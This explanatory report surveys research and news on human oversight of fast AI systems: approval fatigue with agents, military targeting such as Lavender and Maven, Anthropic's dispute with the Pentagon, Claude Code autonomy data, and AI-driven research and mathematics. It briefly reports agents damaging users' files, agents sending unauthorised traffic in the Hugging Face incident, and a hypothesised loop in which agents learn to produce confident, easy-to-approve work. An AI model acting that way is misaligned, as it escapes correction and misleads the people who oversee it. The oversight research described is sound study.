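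Some harmful actions look innocent even to a careful reader. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays and collected 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

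| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having more information, and the further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Someone reviewing 200 requests a day would need about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the organised display, so reviewing each decision carefully makes it harder to get through them all.

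Making review faster can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In the last study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than with the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

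In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent and let them decide when each solution was ready. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the instructions warned that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but some of it would have gone into fixing it.

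Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

### How approval becomes routine

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. Their account runs roughly as follows:

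1. An agent asks for approval so often, and produces so much material, that people stop examining each request.
2. As the agent does more of the work, people get less practice and lose track of what it is doing.
3. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents, so a hasty approval counts as a success.
4. Training then favours work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, and careful review becomes rarer still.

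This is a position paper with no new experiment. Its claims about fatigue and lost practice draw on earlier research and on users' own accounts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), for example, 80 of 290 reports about agents damaging files involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The training loop is hypothetical, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". It is plausible wherever developers reward approval without checking whether it was deserved, but they could break it by training on audited decisions instead.

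Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. The coding experiment partly supports them, since experience with agents did not help people catch defects. It also suggests that people would be worse off if they lost the underlying skill.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At important moments, the system could also prompt users to state what evidence would change their mind or what assumption their approval rests on. The alien experiment tested something close to the first idea. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice followed bad advice less often but took longer on each case. However, participants only had to choose a medicine, not explain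 why. Forming an independent view of an agent's long plan could mean redoing much of the work the user wanted to delegate.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A pause is more useful if it makes the person think. Swaroop and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's advice particularly helped people who tended to follow bad advice. On hard cases under time pressure, it raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. People who relied less on the AI gained little accuracy from the delay, so a rule that slows everyone down would waste some of their time.

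Mitchell and colleagues also propose giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a reviewer can see how they fit. This might well have exposed the forbidden invoice file, but a larger batch is harder to check, and some actions may be impossible to undo by the time anyone reviews them. Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), some developers reduce the burden by starting their oversight earlier, when they configure an agent and plan its work.

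Breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the system address lost attention and skill. The Straits Times notes that airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand on occasion. But people then spend some of their working hours on tasks a machine could do faster, and an employer may see no benefit until something goes wrong. Users may also resist. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

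### From minutes to years

Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes, those of Hossain and colleagues about 20, and the Volvo drivers supervised the car for half an hour. Tests this short can show that people fail soon after being instructed, even without years of boredom, but not how much skill a supervisor loses over years of delegating.

Mistakes were also far more common in these experiments than they would be with a reliable system. Half the requests in the invoice study were unsafe, whereas an employee supervising a reliable system might approve a thousand good actions before seeing a bad one. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, but the results suggest that vigilance fades quickly.

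Real supervisors have advantages that participants lacked. They know their work, have more to lose from a mistake and can learn from their mistakes, though only from the ones they discover. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the increase.

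Employers could measure changes over years by planting known errors in an agent's work and recording how many their staff catch, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A falling catch rate could trigger a break or retraining. But the records would also be workplace surveillance, and staff might learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

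## Military decisions at machine speed

An employer can test a reviewer by planting errors in an agent's work, and loses nothing if the reviewer misses one. Armed forces learn how well their reviewers catch errors mostly from real decisions, where a missed error or a slow answer can kill people. Slowness does more harm in war than in any other setting. But military deadlines range from seconds to years, and the enemy sets only some of them.

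### Missile warning

According to Sandberg, a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Moscow to Washington and about 5 from Islamabad to Delhi. Half an hour is just long enough for one government to telephone the other and negotiate. Suppose staff need five minutes to confirm a warning, five to brief the leader and five to pass on an order. That leaves 15 of the 30 minutes for the leader to think. If the flight took only 5 minutes, the leader would have to give the order at the moment of launch, ten minutes before the briefing ended. In practice, the leader would have to choose a response beforehand or let someone else choose.

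The missile's flight time sets this deadline, even if everyone involved thinks at the same speed. Faster thinking would only partly ease the time pressure. An AI adviser at k = 1,000 could do more than 80 hours of thinking in five minutes, but it would still have to wait for radar data.

The best-known false alarm shows why waiting matters. Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, describes how Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on the night of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even. But the warning system was new, five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, and ground radar showed nothing, so he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The warning system had misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

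Petrov did not command any missiles, and his superiors might have had their own doubts, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. A machine could have reached the same doubts in a millisecond. Having time to consult a second sensor is what helped, and a five-minute missile flight might not allow that. Governments can give themselves more time by keeping submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so that they don't have to decide before the first missile lands.

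### Weapons that fire without asking

A missile flying at twice the speed of sound reaches a ship about 30 seconds after it appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away. A gun with a range of two kilometres has about three seconds to hit it. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defences that can attack incoming missiles or rockets on their own while people supervise.

People still make several decisions about weapons that can fire automatically. On US warships with the Aegis combat system, the crew writes rules beforehand for what counts as a threat, based on features such as speed and direction. The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and the crew can stop it from firing. Control in advance suits this task because an object flying straight at a ship at twice the speed of sound is rarely harmless.

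During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Scharre attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, because crews trusted the system too much. But giving hurried people the final decision isn't reliably safer. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

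### Twenty seconds per target

Most bombing targets are not incoming aircraft or weapons. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) described an AI system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

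The Israeli military disputed this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it also said its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rule.

The deadline did not require such short reviews. IMEMC, a Palestinian news service, cites a figure of 37,000 marked people. Reviewing each one for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 officers working eight hours a day could finish in 26 days. Officers have to check whether someone is at home just before a strike, but they can check the person's identity weeks earlier. IMEMC also reports that some strikes on homes missed their targets because officers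 had not verified in real time that the person was there.

Longer reviews could have mattered a great deal. According to Ynetnews, sources told Abraham that an intelligence unit sampled Lavender's results and found them 90% accurate. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly, and confirming that a person was male would have caught few of these errors. An intelligence officer said superiors were "always pressuring us" for more targets. That pressure came from a policy about how many people to strike. A slower computer would have made the policy harder to carry out but would not have changed it.

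RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems. Testimony of this kind can show that formal approval sometimes involves no meaningful review, but not how often. The people who speak to journalists may have seen the worst cases, and nobody has published a random sample of approvals with the time each one took.

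A reviewer in this position also takes the blame. The Straits Times cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sandberg describes a similar bind for drone pilots. They are the slowest part of the system, so superiors blame them for delays, but they are also responsible if they hurry and choose wrongly.

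### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, puts the number of targets struck at over 1,000 in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 in 38 days. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey points out in Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) that US forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, while the coalition against Islamic State took about six months to strike its first 2,000.

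The main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, then suggests and ranks targets. Anthropic's model Claude helped it analyse this material. In an earlier demonstration, a 20-person team using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that such tools had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

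Reviews do not have to get shorter when AI produces targets faster. At an hour per target, 125 people could have reviewed the first day's 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, and Maven has more than 50,000 users. Planners normally take 72 hours to prepare each day's air missions, according to CSET, which sees AI as a chance to shorten that cycle. Commanders can use the time AI saves to check more carefully or to strike more often. A Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes (The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*). A team could spend 24 hours checking that plan and still finish in less than a sixth of the original time.

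Some wartime information is urgent. Brennan reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A jet that flies 15 kilometres a minute covers 300 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the old warnings could arrive long after the danger. Mobile missile launchers also leave little time for review, because they can drive away.

The worst known strike of the war came on its first day, when a missile destroyed a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's account. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which summarises American newspaper reports, says preliminary findings pointed to an American missile and outdated coordinates. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and its murals were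 visible in satellite images. The building was a fixed location and the United States chose when to start the war, so American analysts had had about nine years to notice the change.

AI's part in the strike is still uncertain because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Banker reported in March that it was unclear whether AI had played any role. Later reports that O'Connor cites mention ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said that AI can produce that kind of error faster if it copies the way staff already work.

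Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that the United States removed people from targeting decisions. People were probably still involved, but that doesn't show how carefully they reviewed each target. Claims that AI makes strikes more precise also need evidence. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined early US use of AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm.

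The tempo did not win the war either. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Choosing targets was no longer the bottleneck, but commanders still had to work out which strikes, if any, would make Iran give way.

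### Could a war start like a flash crash?

Scharre, who works at the think tank CNAS, worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other and escalate before leaders can intervene, much as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. He warns that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock exchanges have (CNAS, 2018).

Sandberg's account of feedback helps separate the two conditions for such a war. Suppose each side answers an attack with one g times as large. After ten replies, the attacks are g¹⁰ times the size of the first. If g is 1.5, they are about 58 times as large, and if g is 0.5, they have shrunk to about a thousandth. When g is 1.5, leaders have ten hours to stop those ten replies if people reply once an hour, but only ten seconds if machines reply once a second. Faster replies leave leaders less time to intervene, but the attacks grow only if the rules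 people give the machines make g greater than 1. If g is below 1, faster replies end the fighting sooner.

In a fictional scenario published by NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, China and the United States slide into a limited nuclear exchange in under two hours, each believing it is acting in self-defence. The scenario doesn't depend on autonomous weapons, because leaders on both sides authorise the exchange. They have time to decide, but not enough to find out what is happening. Like any thought experiment, the scenario can't show how likely such a war is.

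*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) instead forecasts that the main unintended effects of military automation will be unmanageable administrative complexity and suffering in long, limited conflicts. The Iran war, unresolved after nine months, fits this forecast better than it fits a flash war, though one war is weak evidence. Ships and troops also take hours or days to move, which slows escalation. The danger of rapid escalation is greatest for cyberattacks and for weapons already within range of each other.

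The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that armed forces should learn from the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash. A stock exchange can pause every trader at once, but nobody can pause two enemies that way. Each side can still limit its own systems, for example by forbidding any reply larger than the attack it answers, which keeps its g at or below 1. A limit on one side helps even if the other side refuses one. If one side's g is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5, each pair of replies multiplies the size of the attacks by 0.75, so the attacks shrink over time.

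War on the Rocks also warns that agents that coordinate at machine speed, as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 incident, could outpace oversight if they entered a chain of command.

### Pressure from rivals

Armed forces often justify automation by pointing to what their rivals might do. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, quotes the former deputy defence secretary Bob Work, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. The question is hard because the faster side can win a short fight before its opponent has made a better decision. In a longer conflict, though, its bad decisions could still lead to defeat.

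American policy already reflects this pressure. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's AI strategy treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that don't reliably do what their users intend. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief in 2024, said at a government symposium that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024). Commanders insist in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that AI will support decisions to strike but not control them.

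A ship's crew has 30 seconds to respond to an incoming missile, whatever any government decides about AI. By contrast, a headquarters might halve its review time because it expects a rival to do the same. If both sides kept the longer review, neither would fall behind, but each would need some assurance that the other was keeping it too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose a limit of its own. It let the US armed forces use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dates below come mostly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

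| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 28 February | The war with Iran begins, with Claude still in use |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules that the Pentagon acted illegally |
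| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different law |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its systems, while civilian agencies can continue to use it, according to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*. Anthropic can still appeal.

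TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued today's models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own, and that the Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how it operates. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing was not speed, and it would be just as good a reason if the models were slow.

Claude was so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon kept using it in the bombing campaign after ordering its removal, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. That dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power in the dispute, but only until the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) names Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible replacements. A limit set by one company may therefore have little effect unless its competitors set the same one.

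### Talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could give rivals some of the assurance they lack. The parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, after a UN expert group had drafted elements for an agreement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked governments to spend a year negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

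Over 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia obstructed stronger limits and the United States did not support binding rules. After negotiating through the night, the parties agreed only to keep working on a possible agreement until 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant step but conceded that it fell short of the secretary-general's hopes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots pointed out that governments had already been discussing the subject for 13 years.

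Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. A ship's gun in automatic mode fits this definition, so negotiators would have to decide whether to permit it and under what conditions. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds provides human input, at least formally. A treaty would cover that officer's decisions only if it also specified what a human review must include.

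## AI agents in use: software, security, research and mathematics

Software developers who supervise AI agents have an easier job than an officer who approves airstrikes, because they can usually take as long as they like over a decision and can undo most mistakes. Their habits therefore show how closely people who aren't rushed watch fast systems.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user tells it to stop asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and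 stopping.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be an improvement, because people who face constant permission requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges this problem, and laboratory experiments on approval also found it. But the data don't show how many of the agent's mistakes the interruptions caught. Experienced users didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and some of them may not have been watching.

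The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand ran longer than 25 minutes, and by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes. A developer who started 100 turns a day would have seen one that long about every two working weeks. Agents have improved a great deal since then and may well run for longer now.

Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. A question lets the user make a decision without having to spot a problem in time, but this helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

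Supervision has probably declined partly because the agents work better. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The number of steps in a task also matters. In agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved to some degree in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that a long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one. That would be just as true of an agent that worked at human speed.

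Anthropic classed 0.8% of these agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. That is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in its sample.

### Eight times as much code

In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, according to a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later judged that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from the tools by early 2026, but it had trouble measuring this. One reason was that some developers now ran several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents and answers her email while they work, the exact time she spent on each task can't be determined.

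In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, his models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

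Code can grow faster than results. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, and every result needs a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, she could spend all her time on the other work and produce twice as many results, using twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of her time, or that each result now used more code. A commenter on Kwa's note describes something like the second possibility, saying their team can test more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often as before.

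Someone also has to review the extra code. If a contributor used to spend five hours a week on review, eight times as much code would take 40 hours at the same pace. Contributors must read faster, read less or leave part of the review to software. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes "management by exception", in which a program works through a backlog of tasks and people step in only when something fails. A defect that passes every automatic check doesn't register as a failure, so a person may never see it.

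Developers can still notice what an agent is doing, stop it and refuse its work, and their employers treat their approval as the one that counts. Of the five tests of a meaningful actor, understanding is the one they are most at risk of failing. Their leverage also depends on how much their employers value having someone who understands the code.

### The race to fix a flaw

When a flaw in widely used software becomes known, attackers need time to build a working attack. Defenders need time to write a fix, and then every owner has to install it. A website is exposed for

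(time to write the fix + time to install it) − time to build the attack

Suppose the attack takes three days to build, the fix takes two days to write, and the owner installs it four days later. The site is exposed for three days. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at writing code but the owner still takes four days, the exposure grows to 3.9 days. Attackers gain more in this example because AI speeds up all their work, while defenders still spend most of their time on installation.

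If AI writes the attack sooner, the exposure grows by the same amount whether the AI thinks faster or needs fewer attempts. In either case, defenders don't have to match the attacker's speed if they have a crude measure ready. The owner in this example could limit access to the site until the fix is in place, which takes authority and a few minutes' work but no understanding of the flaw. The owner of a small shop's website may have the same authority but not notice the problem, because she doesn't follow security news.

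A speed gap also makes it more harmful when people are slow to understand what agents are doing. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers took about two months to grasp what the unauthorised traffic meant. An agent thinking 50 times as fast as a person (k = 50) would do more than eight years of thinking in that time. METR published an independent investigation of the incident in August.

### AI research at twice the pace

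From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

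METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, not as a replacement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, researchers with the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Even so, a twelvefold gain at some tasks is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because by Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster doubles the overall pace.

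Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of AI's contribution came from faster coding, from more experiments and from better ideas. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

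People close to this work were slow to notice the change. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret their evidence.

Anthropic's leaders have the authority to slow their own research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown while the company's models were improving at twice their earlier rate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. A company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals, and would face the same risk even if all their AI systems thought at human speed.

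### Choosing what to try next

AI could speed up research a great deal while people continued to choose the experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models make that choice, using eight open-ended problems from AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model designed the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, at least two on each problem. The best attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

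Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip. Thinking time did not count towards this limit for the model or the experts, so the test measures the quality of their choices more than their speed of thought. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it would need about 17 chip-hours to get as far as they did in 40. The plausible range for this ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could run about 32 of the model's attempts for the price of one expert's.

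A researcher who chooses experiments well has fewer to wait for. Jaffe and Sherburn also made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to predict results and to read more widely. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4 and its cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 final solutions sampled from the models contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, two models became roughly half as efficient. With so few problems this too could be chance, and the experts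 were not tested with the rule hidden.

*TasteVal* gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Experienced researchers don't fully agree about such choices. Anthropic built a test from pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's preferred proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

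Models also do less well outside computing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real biology laboratories up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what each laboratory decided. The laboratories may not always have chosen well, so an agent could lose marks for a better idea. But a one-sentence hint helped the agents, which suggests that they often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it.

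People in AI research still decide which questions to pursue, which surprising results to believe and how much computing power each project gets. Those decisions matter more when each one directs more work. If an AI system does a month of experiments in a day, a manager who picks the wrong question for that day wastes a month of work.

### Producing a proof and understanding it

Mathematical research rarely has to wait for experiments, and computers can check proofs. AI systems have recently solved open mathematical problems on an unprecedented scale, which could be due to faster thinking, better thinking or more attempts.

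One large release helps to separate these explanations. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written papers on 6 October 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 long-standing problems. The average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. Even at k = 1,000, three hours equals only 3,000 hours of human thinking, or a year and a half of full-time work. Mathematicians had surely spent longer than that on the best-known of these problems over the decades. One mind may achieve more in 3,000 unbroken hours than many people do in the same total, but the results still point to superior ability. Volume helps to explain the number of solutions, since OpenAI's agents tried 4,000 problems and at least partly solved about one in eleven.

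The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that people still have work to do after a machine finds a result. In 2008, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering questions about random data. A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to work on the problem and had a complete proof on the third day. Most of these details come from Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

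| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Find the proof | The AI system, by the third day |
| Check every step | Lean, a proof-checking program, in two independent versions |
| Write the first draft of the paper | AI models |
| Confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture | Left to human readers |
| Work through the argument | Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August |
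| Answer for the paper's correctness | David Turturean, who developed the system |

Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians cared about. Aaronson accepted the proof as correct before he fully understood it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. The company kept the result private until Anthropic's model was close to release, which gave specialists time to study the result and explain it to others.

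People can sometimes absorb a new idea quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved a conjecture in geometry that had been open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports. At one problem a week, a single team would need about seven years to absorb the 372 problems in the October release. Specialists in different fields can work in parallel, but each field has few of them, and many of the papers run to over 100 pages. Only 127 of the problems came with code that let a computer check the proof. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had such code, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

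### What mathematicians want from mathematics

The value of a proof that few people understand depends on its use. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm can run it without knowing why it works, but many mathematicians see understanding as the main product of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. The blog post *Slopocalypse* argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving famous problems only because solutions used to be a good sign of new understanding. An AI company can now solve such problems without adding much understanding.

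Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry before they have produced new techniques and questions. More than 8,000 colleagues signed the letter. But closing a line of inquiry can also be useful. Turturean describes the Aaronson-Ambainis proof as a negative result that lets researchers stop pursuing an approach that can't work.

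Mathematicians have responded to AI in very different ways. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using an AI model for routine work that would once have taken weeks, and compared himself to a conductor who no longer has to be the whole orchestra. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, twice saw a model solve on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on, and found it "not particularly pleasant". The Association for Human Mathematics urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and to put human understanding at the centre of science, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, which says the mathematician Terence Tao shared the statement. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to draft recommendations on matters such as evaluating research and working with AI companies, according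 to Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026).

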